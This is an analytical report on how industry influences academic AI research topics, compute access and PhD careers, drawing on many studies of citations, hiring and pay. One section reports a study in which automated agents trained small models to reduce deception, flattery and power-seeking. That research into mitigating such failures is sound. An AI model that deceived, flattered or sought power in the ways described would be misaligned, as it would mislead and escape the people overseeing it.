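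Citations are the usual evidence for such influence. In the same data, AI papers involving a company averaged 26 citations, compared with 14 for others. Klinger and colleagues' estimates imply that company papers still got about twice as many citations after adjusting for the year, the number of contributors and the topic. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues also found that papers by company-only teams tend to attract more attention (*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, 2024). *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* compared generative AI papers from a set of companies and universities. The companies averaged 78 citations per paper and the universities averaged 22.

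But a citation doesn't show that anybody changed topic. A biologist who uses Meta's PyTorch software to count dolphins may cite the paper that introduced it, but would have studied dolphins anyway. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) gives more direct evidence about methods. It credits Google, OpenAI and Meta with a large fraction of the algorithmic innovations behind large language models. Academics who adopted these methods were following companies in at least that sense.

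There is also plenty of evidence that academics lead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in *Comparing Corporate and University Publication Activity in AI/ML* that papers written only by university authors have made up a steady majority of the 100 most-cited machine-learning papers since 2010. This is compatible with companies' higher averages because universities publish many more papers. Zhao and colleagues found that university work received more than half of all citations in language processing in every period, although its share began to shrink in 2013.

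The lead in AI research has often passed between companies and universities. In Zhao and colleagues' account of machine translation, IBM developed the statistical approach in the early 1990s and Google brought it to the public in 2006. Academics then proposed neural methods that began to replace it around 2014. Three years later, researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Similarly, researchers at Cornell developed model distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and about a decade later Hinton's team at Google extended it to neural networks with the company's data and machines.

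A third possibility is that companies and academics both moved toward deep learning because it worked. The timing fits, since AlexNet came from a university and much of the corporate investment followed. This could also explain why fewer papers were published on some older language tasks after 2022. If one general model can correct grammar and translate, fewer people will spend years building a separate system for each, whoever pays them.

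But a method's success is hard to separate from the companies that funded it. Language models improved partly because companies spent enormous sums on training them. If the same money had gone into another approach, academics might now be following that one. Zhao and colleagues found that papers mentioning hardware such as graphics chips cited university work less than other papers did, even among papers with similar dates and numbers of authors. This could mean that a need for compute draws academics toward companies' research, or that companies have done more of the relevant work.

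If companies pulled academics along, universities with close company ties should have changed topics earlier and further than similar universities without them, whereas ties should matter less if everybody was responding to the same discovery. Research at MIT, Stanford and other universities that often work with companies is narrow, which fits the first explanation, but these universities also had the people and equipment to adopt deep learning early without any company's help. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed companies' influence on the field's direction and did not test it.

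Research on social media is a useful comparison because no technical breakthrough obviously favours one topic over another. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 49% of published studies had ties to industry. Ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation, which directs attention to users' choices. They were sparse in research on how the platforms work, where a company has more to lose. This pattern matches companies' interests, but companies may have produced it by supporting people who already studied users, without changing what anyone chose to study.

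### Closer to an experiment

The best evidence on cause comes from researchers who work for a university and a company at the same time. *I, Google* (Yue, 2023) identified 3,965 of them in AI, with 77,847 papers, and compared what each person wrote with company teams and with university teams. This controls for lasting differences in talent or taste between researchers. At leading AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations, about three times the average of 38 for other papers. For the same researcher, company involvement raised citations by only 12% to 44%, so most of the raw gap came from companies attracting people whose work was already highly cited.

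The same researcher was also more likely to write about computer science, engineering or language processing when working with a company team, and less likely to write about medicine, biochemistry or physics. This is the strongest evidence that company involvement affects what researchers study, because differences between researchers alone can't explain it.

Yue's comparison still isn't a true experiment, because nobody assigned the projects at random. A researcher might take an idea about translation to Google and one about proteins to a university hospital. The comparison would then show a company effect even if the researcher would have pursued both ideas without Google. The results also concern people who had already agreed to work for a company, so they may not apply to a student who only uses a company's models.

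Another approach is to study a company product that changed research by accident. In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis used Microsoft's Kinect, a motion-sensing system. Outsiders hacked it soon after its release, which unexpectedly gave researchers a tool that automated part of their work. Because Kinect wasn't designed for their research, a study can compare the topics they worked on before and after it arrived. It can then check whether the topics of researchers with less use for the tool changed in the same way.

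The same design would be harder to apply to DeepSeek-R1, because some researchers would have moved to reasoning without it. A study would need a comparison group that was just as interested in reasoning but couldn't easily use the model, and few such people exist because the model was released openly. The design would also miss any influence companies may have on topics through jobs and citations, because it can only detect the effect of a particular tool.

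Klinger and colleagues suggest following researchers who move from universities to companies to see whether their topics change. This would be informative, especially if their topics changed after the move rather than in the months before it. But people often move because they have become interested in what a company does, which would make the company's influence look larger than it is.

Company fellowships might allow a cleaner test. A researcher could compare students who narrowly won a fellowship with those who narrowly missed, and follow their topics for the rest of the doctorate. The two groups should have started with similar interests and ability. If only the winners moved toward the company's problems, the fellowship would be the likely reason. The company would have to share its scores and the names of rejected applicants.

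## Can university researchers still contribute where companies lead?

Many students will keep choosing language model problems that hundreds of company researchers already work on. LeCun told students they had nothing to bring to that work. He could be right because universities lack the equipment to take part, or because their researchers would only find what a company was about to find anyway.

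### Who lost ground after 2012

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) examined whether the rise of deep learning had pushed anyone out of the leading conferences. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 prestigious computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten were AI conferences, and the other 47 covered subjects that deep learning had changed much less, such as mobile computing.

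They treated AlexNet's win in 2012 as an unexpected shock. They estimated how many papers each group of institutions would have published at each AI conference without it, using trends at the other 47 conferences fitted to that AI conference's record before 2012. The table shows the difference between the actual and estimated numbers of papers per AI conference per year. The first count credits a paper in full to every group with an author on it, while the second splits each paper among its authors.

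| Group | Full credit | Split credit |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44 | +22 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 | +18 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | No clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | No clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 | −12 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 | −7 |

The second count is the better test of displacement because the shares of each paper add up to one, so if companies gain, others must lose. By this count, every group of universities outside the top 50 lost ground. Ahmed and Wahed also repeated the analysis twice, once with a made-up shock in 2009 and once with software engineering conferences instead of AI ones. Neither test produced an effect, which makes it more likely that deep learning caused the original effect.

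Joint papers by companies and universities increased by about 41 per conference per year, compared with eight for papers by companies alone. Academics seem to have led much of this joint work. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) studied 1,919 joint papers from two AI conferences and found that most had first authors from academia. But the increase in joint papers was about six times as large for the top 50 universities as for those ranked 301–500, so a student's chance of publishing on problems that companies value depended a good deal on the university.

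Ahmed and Wahed blame the compute divide, which is the weakest part of their argument because they didn't measure any group's equipment. They used a yearly estimate of the compute behind the best-known models, which is the same for every institution in a given year. Salaries, private datasets or anything else that grew after 2012 could have produced the same pattern. They also found that lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods, such as support vector machines, but that could be because those universities lacked either chips or people who knew deep learning.

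In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States in 2022 and asked what they would buy first if their project's budget doubled. About half would have hired people, and a fifth would have bought compute. Over the previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute, but 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. The survey predates ChatGPT, and it recruited academics who had published at leading venues, so it probably missed those who had given up on these venues for lack of equipment.

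### What a university group can train

Universities have largely stopped building the biggest models. In the early 2010s, academic labs produced about 65% of the notable models that used the most compute for their time, but a decade later they produced about 10% (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024, *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*).

University researchers can still train smaller models. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academics, most of them doctoral students. A typical respondent could use four graphics chips for days at a time, and some could for weeks. Khandelwal and colleagues then timed a few training steps on various machines and calculated how long it would take to train existing models from scratch. The table shows the results in days for Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published the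 full training recipe. The H100 chip is the faster successor to the A100.

| Parameters | Four A100s | Eight A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 410 million | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 | 77 | 32 |

The one-billion-parameter model's developers originally trained it on 64 chips for three days. On four A100s, the same training would take 41 days with default software settings and 18 days with better ones. Configuring the software well therefore saved more time than doubling the number of chips would have.

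These times are for a single run. A student who wants to compare ten ways of training a one-billion-parameter model needs about 180 days on four A100s, or 40 days on eight H100s. Only a tenth of the respondents had any access to H100s. Many experiments on how training works are practical only with models far smaller than the ones companies sell, and a result from a small model may not hold for a large one.

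Most academics avoid this problem by starting with a model that someone else has trained. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 6,500 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Only 13% of the papers were about training a model from scratch, while about half were about running finished models and 36% were about adapting them.

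The accepted papers used a median of four chips. The true median may be higher, because only about 17% of papers reported how many chips they used, and when Hao and colleagues checked with authors, 46% had used more than they reported. It is still tiny by a company's standards. Academics were the senior authors of 4,851 papers, and company researchers of 1,425. Software engineering shows a similar pattern. *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (2026) reports that, at one of the field's leading conferences, university researchers with no company co-author wrote 63% of the papers on large language models and 71% of the other papers.

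Universities can take part, but most depend on what companies release. Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most used in the papers Hao and colleagues examined. Besiroglu and colleagues had earlier seen the same dependence on Google's BERT, which 65 NeurIPS papers studied in 2021, more than three times as many as in 2019. Companies benefit too, because outsiders test and improve their models for free.

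Relying on released models also limits the questions a student can answer. If the company keeps the training data private, a student can study what the model does but will struggle to find out which data led to that behavior. This is one reason academics still use the Pythia models, whose training data is public, even though they are much weaker than newer models.

### Student work that companies adopted

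Whether companies use the results is a better test of university researchers' contributions than publication, which is a low bar. Two methods by doctoral students at Stanford and their colleagues easily pass this test.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, simplified the way developers train chatbots on people's preferences. The usual method first trained a separate model to predict a reward, meaning how much people would like an answer. It then used reinforcement learning to raise the chatbot's predicted reward without letting it drift too far from its original behaviour. The Stanford group used the fact that the best possible chatbot for any given reward satisfies a simple equation:

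reward = β × log(new probability ÷ original probability) + a term that depends only on the question

The probabilities are those the chatbot gives to an answer after and before training, and β sets how strongly the method discourages drift. If people compare two answers to the same question, the last term is the same for both and cancels out. The developer can therefore skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly by minimising:

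loss = −log σ(β × [log ratio for the preferred answer − log ratio for the rejected answer])

Each log ratio is the logarithm in the first equation, and σ converts any number into a probability. At the start both log ratios are zero, so the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the rejected answer's, the loss falls to 0.63.

The group tested DPO on models of up to about six billion parameters, including some that other organisations had released. Meta later used DPO to train Llama 3.

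FlashAttention (2022) made the Transformer faster. A Transformer compares every piece of a text with every other, so a text of 8,000 pieces produces a table of 64 million scores. A graphics chip calculates the scores quickly but loses time moving the table in and out of its large, slow memory. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks that fit in the chip's small, fast memory and keeps running totals, so the chip never stores the whole table. Khandelwal and colleagues include it among the speed-ups that have no downside for the user.

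DPO and FlashAttention both helped companies do something they already wanted to do, and companies could apply them to models far larger than any the students had trained. The students didn't need much compute to show that the methods worked, and they didn't have to build a better language model than a company's. DPO depended on a piece of algebra and access to released models, and FlashAttention depended on a close understanding of how chips move data.

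Still, these are two of the field's best-known successes, and nobody has counted the student methods that companies tried and dropped, or had already invented without telling anyone.

### Work that companies overtook

Yong's collection of toxic prompts, which the team abandoned after being scooped, is a modest example of the opposite outcome. Mathematics has a more dramatic one. According to *OpenAI 威胁数学家* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, spent almost a year using AI to study whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. By August 2026 they had made progress on related equations and were turning AI-written proofs into papers people could read.

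On September 1 OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar award. It set about 10,000 AI agents to work on the fluid-flow problem, and 88 hours later it had a solution for a version with a smooth outside force. Buckmaster and OpenAI dispute the credit, and OpenAI denies having seen Buckmaster's work with Alpöge. In November the pair released a proof for a version with no outside force, according to the mathematician Terence Tao.

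Neither researcher was a student, and the problem was not in AI. But the same thing could happen to any student whose project has a clearly stated goal and a reliable way to check success, because a company that learns the goal is within reach can put far more resources into it. Yong's project was also easy to overtake, since a larger team could collect the same kind of prompts faster. Yong recovered by turning to a question that was still open, and Buckmaster and Alpöge by proving a stronger result. In both cases, what they had learned was still useful after someone else published first.

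### When companies stop publishing

Students can avoid repeating a company's work only if they know about it. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that by April 2025 Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, citing *Financial Times* interviews with seven current and former staff. The changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper today. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that researchers could not publish some papers at all, including comparisons that made Google's Gemini models look bad.

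The projects in Hao and colleagues' survey took a median of 123 days, so a student could start and finish one in the six months that a company's paper on the same question is held before release.

Many smaller companies publish almost nothing. 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, describes how a Stanford team searched for papers by 317 AI start-ups, each worth more than a billion dollars at some point, and found that more than half had never led one. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where companies now announce much of their work. Nur Ahmed commented that drug companies can protect a published discovery with a patent, whereas AI companies often gain little from publishing.

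Companies that do publish also release their code less often than academic teams. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that academic teams released their code about 81% of the time and company teams about 49%. The sample is small, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Research that duplicates a company's secret work can still be valuable. If the company never publishes its solution, a student who finds it independently makes it public for the first time and gets the credit. The student is worse off if the company publishes just before the thesis is ready. Delayed publication is therefore a bigger danger to students than permanent secrecy, although permanent secrecy does more harm to the public.

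A student can reduce the risk by choosing questions a company has little interest in answering publicly. If managers at Google DeepMind hold back unflattering comparisons, academics can make them instead. But they need access that doesn't give the company a veto. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic and OpenAI have sought considerable control over what outside evaluators may publish because they worry about trade secrets. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying open-weight models.

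### When AI agents do the research

Students may soon compete with AI agents as well as company staff. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether agents could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception and flattery. For each kind, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing the results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

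Chen and colleagues scored a method on three to five benchmarks by how much of the possible improvement it achieved on each:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than a simple average would. A method that closed 40%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 25%, and one that failed to improve on even one of them would score zero. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

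Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

The contest favoured the agents, which learned from each attempt and kept the best of about 150, while the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of two points, the top scorer would look about five points better than it was. Luck can't explain the whole result, because the agents' top methods also improved all ten behaviours on benchmarks the agents had never seen. But a student who could run 150 experiments would also do better than one who had to guess.

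The agents relied heavily on earlier human work. For power-seeking, 95% of their methods trained on preferences, mostly with DPO. In the one run where Chen and colleagues removed the literature review, the agents' score fell by nearly nine points. A student who invents a new method as useful as DPO would give such agents something new to use, but adjusting DPO to raise a benchmark score is work the agents already do well. Running five agents for 48 hours costs at most $960, at about $4 an hour each, plus the chips. Chen and colleagues have released their code, so a student with a modest grant can use the agents too.

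Chen and colleagues' experiment included only problems with good benchmarks, so it can't show that people would have an advantage if they moved to problems that are hard to score. A student's adviser and reviewers may also find it hard to tell whether work on such a problem has succeeded. Chen and colleagues do suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. They also warn that some dangerous behaviours are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for them.

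Any advantage could also be short-lived, since a student who builds a good test for a neglected problem makes that problem easier for agents to work on. The test would still be a contribution. When agents trained against only one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to others, so somebody has to design several that measure the same behaviour in different ways.

Agents will probably make slower progress where each experiment takes a long time. Some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, and agents that can run hundreds of half-hour experiments could run very few experiments that take days. A student would wait just as long for each result, so choosing the right experiment first would matter more.

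## What the choice of problem does to a student's career

Employers judge new PhDs largely by the papers in their theses, so a doctoral student's choice of problem affects the student's career as well as the field. Most new AI graduates go to companies, although fewer do than a few years ago. The table shows the first jobs of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada. Stanford HAI took the figures from the Taulbee Survey, an annual survey of university computing departments.

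| Year | Industry | Academia | All three sectors, with government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 154 | 49% |
| 2015 | 77 | 42 | 123 | 63% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 219 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 362 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 442 | 65% |

These figures leave out graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in some other situation. Counting them lowers industry's share in 2024 to about 63%.

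Companies hired about as many new AI PhDs in 2024 as in 2022, while the number of graduates rose by 22%. Stanford HAI treats the resulting fall in the share going to industry as a challenge to the idea that experts are fleeing universities. More graduates may have preferred universities, or companies may have had no jobs for the extra people. The academic figures also don't separate professorships from temporary research posts.

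The fall may already be over. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* reports that industry's share of new US PhDs across all computing subjects dropped from 63% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, then recovered to 61% in 2025. The recovery is somewhat uncertain because departments gave no job information for more than a quarter of the 2025 graduates.

### What companies and universities pay

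Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census records of their earnings from 2001 to 2021. Over that period, the threshold for the top 1% of earners rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million among researchers in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 among those in academia, in 2015 dollars.

Most researchers earn far less than that. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged about $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, and women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. The academic averages include doctoral students and part-time teachers, so they understate what a professor earns. It is fairer to compare people who changed jobs. AI researchers who left academia for industry gained about 63% in earnings relative to similar researchers who moved between academic jobs. For scientists in general, the gain was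 23%.

About 70% of the AI researchers who left academia for industry stayed there over the next five years. Three years after moving, they were publishing about 64% fewer papers than if they had followed the same path as those who remained in academia, which would make it harder to compete for a professorship later.

The Census figures end before ChatGPT's release, and more recent estimates of pay are mostly informal. jasonppy, a blogger who began an AI doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 2021, puts the pay of entry-level research scientists at large technology companies at $300,000 to $700,000 a year. A doctoral student lives on $20,000 to $40,000. But the blogger adds that someone who spent the same five years as a software engineer might earn just as much by the end, with a proper salary in the meantime. High pay in AI is therefore a better reason to work in the industry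 than to do a doctorate first.

### A five-year degree in a faster market

At NeurIPS in December 2024, many students near the end of their doctorates were anxious about a job market very different from the one they had expected. In *i sensed anxiety and frustration at NeurIPS'24*, Cho (2024) tries to explain what had changed for these students, some of whom were his own. Kyunghyun Cho is a New York University professor who also works at Prescient Design, a group that uses machine learning to design antibodies.

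In the early 2010s, only a handful of university groups trained people in neural networks. Companies expected the technology to transform their businesses and competed for those groups' graduates. They offered two to five times an academic salary and often let them choose their own topics and publish freely. Students noticed and applied for doctorates in large numbers, while professors switched their groups to deep learning. CSET surveyed 254 AI PhD graduates of leading US universities and found that 48% had chosen an American programme partly for the job opportunities, though 82% named the quality of the education.

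Cho argues that the arrangement could last only as long as the great change stayed about five years away. Once companies had language models to sell, they wanted steady improvements and standard procedures, and they expected researchers to contribute to products. By then universities were also teaching undergraduates and master's students to train and deploy these models, so companies could hire those students for much of the work. Many of the remaining research jobs called for experience with large language models.

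Here is how this might have looked to a student who started in 2019.

| Autumn | The student | The job market |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Chooses a topic with an adviser | Companies hire neural-network researchers to work on many subjects |
| 2020 | Begins a first project | OpenAI has recently introduced GPT-3 |
| 2022 | Has published papers on the topic | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | Would have to delay graduating to start again | Companies turn language models into products |
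| 2024 | Looks for a job | Many openings require experience with language models |

The student's choice was sensible in 2019. The market changed within about two years of ChatGPT's release, too quickly for a fourth-year student to write a new set of papers.

Choosing a topic in the first year because it is fashionable is risky, as a rough calculation shows. If there is a 25% chance each year that companies will lose interest in the topic, it has only a 24% chance of still being in demand five years later, while a topic chosen with two years left has a 56% chance of being in demand at the end. Even if the yearly risk is only 10%, the first-year topic has a 59% chance of lasting the five years. Current job advertisements are therefore a better guide to a last project than to a first one, provided the student has learned skills that carry over.

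A topic can also disappoint students while it is still fashionable, because companies may need fewer people with doctorates once its methods become routine. And a boom brings in many students who will graduate at about the same time. In the departments that the Computing Research Association tracks, new doctoral enrolments in computer science peaked at 1,714 in 2021. Those departments awarded a record 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, 51% more than in 2020. New enrolments fell by 15% that year, so students who started then may have fewer competitors when they graduate around 2030.

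Cho's account draws on conversations and experience, and Cho calls it a stream of thoughts, but it fits the Taulbee figures, in which company hiring of AI PhDs stopped growing after 2022. Cho also gives a reason to doubt that every student needs a thesis on language models. Prescient Design kept hiring PhDs in computer vision, causal machine learning (which tries to separate causes from correlations) and uncertainty quantification (which measures how far to trust a prediction). These subjects were less fashionable, but the company needed people with those skills.

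### When an adviser leaves for a company

Working on a problem that companies value can also make a company more likely to hire the student's adviser. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022) studied what happens to students after AI professors leave for industry. They used LinkedIn profiles to identify 211 AI professors who fully or partly left North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Companies hired 149 of them, and the other 62 founded start-ups. About 43% worked on deep learning.

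Gofman and Jin then used Crunchbase, a database of companies, to find 504 people who had graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and gone on to found AI start-ups. For each university and graduation year, they estimated:

log(1 + number of founders) = year effect + university effect + β × share of AI professors who left + γ × department's rank

The university effect accounts for lasting advantages, such as Stanford's closeness to investors, and the year effect accounts for changes that affected every university. A negative β means fewer students founded AI companies after more professors had left.

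The clearest effect came from tenured professors who left four to six years before the students graduated. When their departure rate was one standard deviation higher, the number of founders was nearly 5% lower. That percentage applies to one plus the number of founders, so the average university, with 0.67 founders per graduating year, would have about 0.08 fewer founders a year, or one fewer every 12 years. Founders from the affected universities also raised about 20% less early funding, or $1.66 million less for an average start-up.

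Gofman and Jin think the students had learned less about AI. The effect was larger at the ten best-ranked departments, when the departing professors worked on deep learning, and among students with a master's degree or a doctorate. Departures had no clear effect on graduates' start-ups in other areas of information technology, which makes a general decline at the university an unlikely explanation. Departures also didn't reduce the number of new doctoral students with prestigious fellowships, so the best applicants apparently weren't going elsewhere.

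Gofman and Jin argue that professors who left four to six years before students graduated had mostly gone before those students arrived. That is true for master's students, but a doctoral student may already have started by then. Start-ups are also only one measure of a career, and by that measure a graduate who takes an excellent job counts the same as one who learned too little to found a company.

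Still, a university may be able to limit the harm when a professor leaves. Simon Business School's *The AI Brain Drain* reports that Gofman and Jin found no measurable effect on start-ups when universities hired a replacement with similar credentials. It also reports that follow-up research found worse outcomes when professors split their time between a university and a company, so part-time arrangements may be worse than leaving entirely. Before joining a group in a popular area, a student would do well to ask who else could supervise the thesis.

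### Does the topic get the job?

Little direct evidence exists on whether a student's topic affects job offers. The best comes from *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026), which matched about 150,000 computer science conference authors with their online career profiles. Each AI paper that a doctoral student had published before graduating raised the predicted chance of a first job at one of six large technology companies by 0.7 percentage points, about 9% of the average rate. PhDs with AI papers were less likely to get a tenure-track post, while papers in other areas of computer science were associated with academic jobs.

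These are only correlations. Suppose 100 students want company jobs and 100 want academic ones. Eighty of the first group and 30 of the second write AI papers. Whatever their topic, 60% of the first group and 10% of the second take company jobs. Then 46% of the students who write AI papers take company jobs, compared with 21% of the others, even though the topic made no difference to anyone's chances.

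Miserocchi and colleagues also looked for an effect that students' preferences couldn't explain. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, publishes its reviews and decisions even for papers it rejects. The researchers compared accepted and rejected authors among some 18,000 who first submitted between 2017 and 2020. They gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones, so that the two groups had the same averages for age, education, past jobs, past publications and several measures of the reviewers' ratings.

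Among students and postdoctoral researchers, acceptance raised the chance of working at one of the six companies three years later by 9.4 percentage points. Some of this increase may reflect better papers, because accepted papers were still rated 0.38 points higher on average, on a ten-point scale, after the weighting. But many rejected authors probably published elsewhere, which would make the effect of publishing look smaller than it is.

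The benefit also differed between men and women. Men's chances of joining one of the large companies rose and stayed higher, while women's rose only briefly. In the first two years after the conference, women were about seven percentage points more likely to have a tenure-track post, but men were no more likely to have one. Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that universities' efforts to hire more women may be part of the reason.

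Everyone in this comparison had submitted a paper to the same AI conference, so it measures the value of getting a paper accepted, not the value of a topic. The comparison between AI papers and other papers does cover topics, but only very broad ones. Neither comparison shows whether a thesis on language models leads to more offers than one on a neglected problem in AI, and most of the papers appeared before companies began hiring heavily for work on language models.

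A student's choice of problem can affect their career indirectly, through citations. Sjögårde and Didegah found that articles in faster-growing topics tend to be cited more, and employers may notice. But employers can also compare candidates with others in the same area, and extra citations shared by the whole topic wouldn't give any of them an advantage.

Researchers could test the effect directly by sending employers applications that differ only in thesis topic and counting the interview invitations. This would separate the effect of the topic from the traits of the students who choose it. It would work less well for senior research jobs, where employers often know the candidates or their advisers.

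### Who can afford an unusual topic

Without such a test, a student has to weigh two kinds of risk. A student working on a popular problem mainly risks someone else publishing first or a new model making the work obsolete. The Texas blogger describes students who spend three months on a task, only for a company to release a model that beats them on that task and nine others. On a neglected problem, a student is less likely to be beaten to a result but may find that few employers understand the work or have a use for it.

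The second danger depends heavily on how many employers a student can approach. Suppose each employer has a 10% chance of making an offer to a student with a popular topic and a 3% chance of making one to a student with an unusual topic, independently of other employers.

| Employers the student can approach | Chance of no offer, popular topic | Chance of no offer, unusual topic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Almost 0% | 5% |
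| 20 | 12% | 54% |

Choosing an unusual topic adds a small risk for a student who can apply anywhere, but a very large one for a student who can approach only 20 employers, perhaps because the others won't sponsor a visa. The added risk is smaller if crowding lowers the chance of an offer on the popular topic.

Many students are in the second position. The Computing Research Association reports that at least half of the computer science doctorates awarded in 2025 went to people from abroad. International graduates often have limited time to find an employer who will sponsor them, so they can't easily wait for one interested in an unusual subject. An academic career may be easier to arrange in one respect, since US law exempts universities from the annual limit on the main skilled-worker visa. That would help a student who chose a neglected problem if other academics valued the work.

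Students who can't get a visa or pay for the trip to a conference also miss the chance to meet recruiters there. Miserocchi and colleagues found that having a paper accepted at ICLR made early-career authors about one percentage point more likely to work for one of that year's smaller corporate sponsors within a year. Acceptance had no effect on employment at companies that sponsored the conference only in the year before or after, which suggests that meeting recruiters in person helps a little.

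Students at less known universities may need a paper at a famous conference more than others do, because fewer employers know their department or adviser. But such a paper may also be harder for them to get, since Ahmed and Wahed found that lower-ranked universities have lost ground at these conferences. These students might do better to become one of the few experts on a smaller problem, especially if a known group of employers or academics already cares about it. If nobody else is interested in the problem, they would have an obscure subject as well as a little-known department.

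Money also limits the choice. The Texas blogger received about $2,000 a month after tax and spent $1,100 of it on rent. A student in that position may be unable to afford a sixth year if a project fails, and neglected problems often require students to build their own data and tools first. Savings, family support or an adviser with secure funding makes the risk easier to take.

*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla et al., 2026) found a similar conflict between values and circumstances among computing students looking for jobs. The survey asked 129 students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States which companies they had applied to and which uses of their work by employers worried them, such as military use or invading privacy. It also asked respondents to explain any application to a company that did something they objected to.

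Most respondents ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical and social issues. Many who had applied despite their concerns said they wanted the money or saw no way to avoid unethical employers. One said they would "take an internship from Satan if it means I don't go homeless". The sample was small, and about 70% were final-year undergraduates or recent graduates, so the results don't show how doctoral students choose research problems. Still, they suggest that appeals to conscience alone won't move many people toward neglected problems if the jobs are elsewhere.

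### Is an AI doctorate still worth doing?

In 2026 some researchers were asking whether students should start AI doctorates. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, had warned PhD students that AI would disrupt their careers. As the MIT professor Phillip Isola summarises the argument, people who expect very capable AI soon should work on things with a short-term effect, before AI makes their projects obsolete.

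Isola answers ten such worries in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026). Some students fear that an AI will do their work better next year, and Isola replies that reaching that point might require the work they do now. Isola also thinks that students outside the leading companies may have more influence because they can publish. The essay is less reassuring about credit. An AI system may use a student's method without anyone knowing whose it was, and Isola says only that people will have to rethink how they assign credit, which won't help a graduate who needs a job before that happens.

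Isola and Sohl-Dickstein agree that near-term benefits matter. Isola argues that even if AI is going to cure cancer, better diagnosis can save lives in the meantime, and the cure may take ten times longer than people expect. But Isola also defends slow, careful study, because people will still need about as long to understand a subject deeply. A student who accepts Isola's view could still choose a ten-year problem that Sohl-Dickstein's forecast would lead them to avoid.

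Jonathan Chu argues in *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever* (2026) that if people stop training to the edge of knowledge, they won't be able to notice or correct an AI system's mistakes, even when they are formally in charge of it. Chu predicts that governments and companies will therefore value experts with sound judgement. The danger is real, but the prediction doesn't follow from it. Society may need such experts without anyone being willing to pay for enough of them, and many problems became neglected in the same way.

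Isola's answer to the timing problem is that a doctoral student's job is to look for the edge of knowledge, so if the edge moves during the five years, the student can move with it. This is good advice for someone with an unrestricted fellowship and a flexible adviser. A student whose stipend comes from a grant for one project is less free to follow it, and would have to ask about changing topics before accepting the place.
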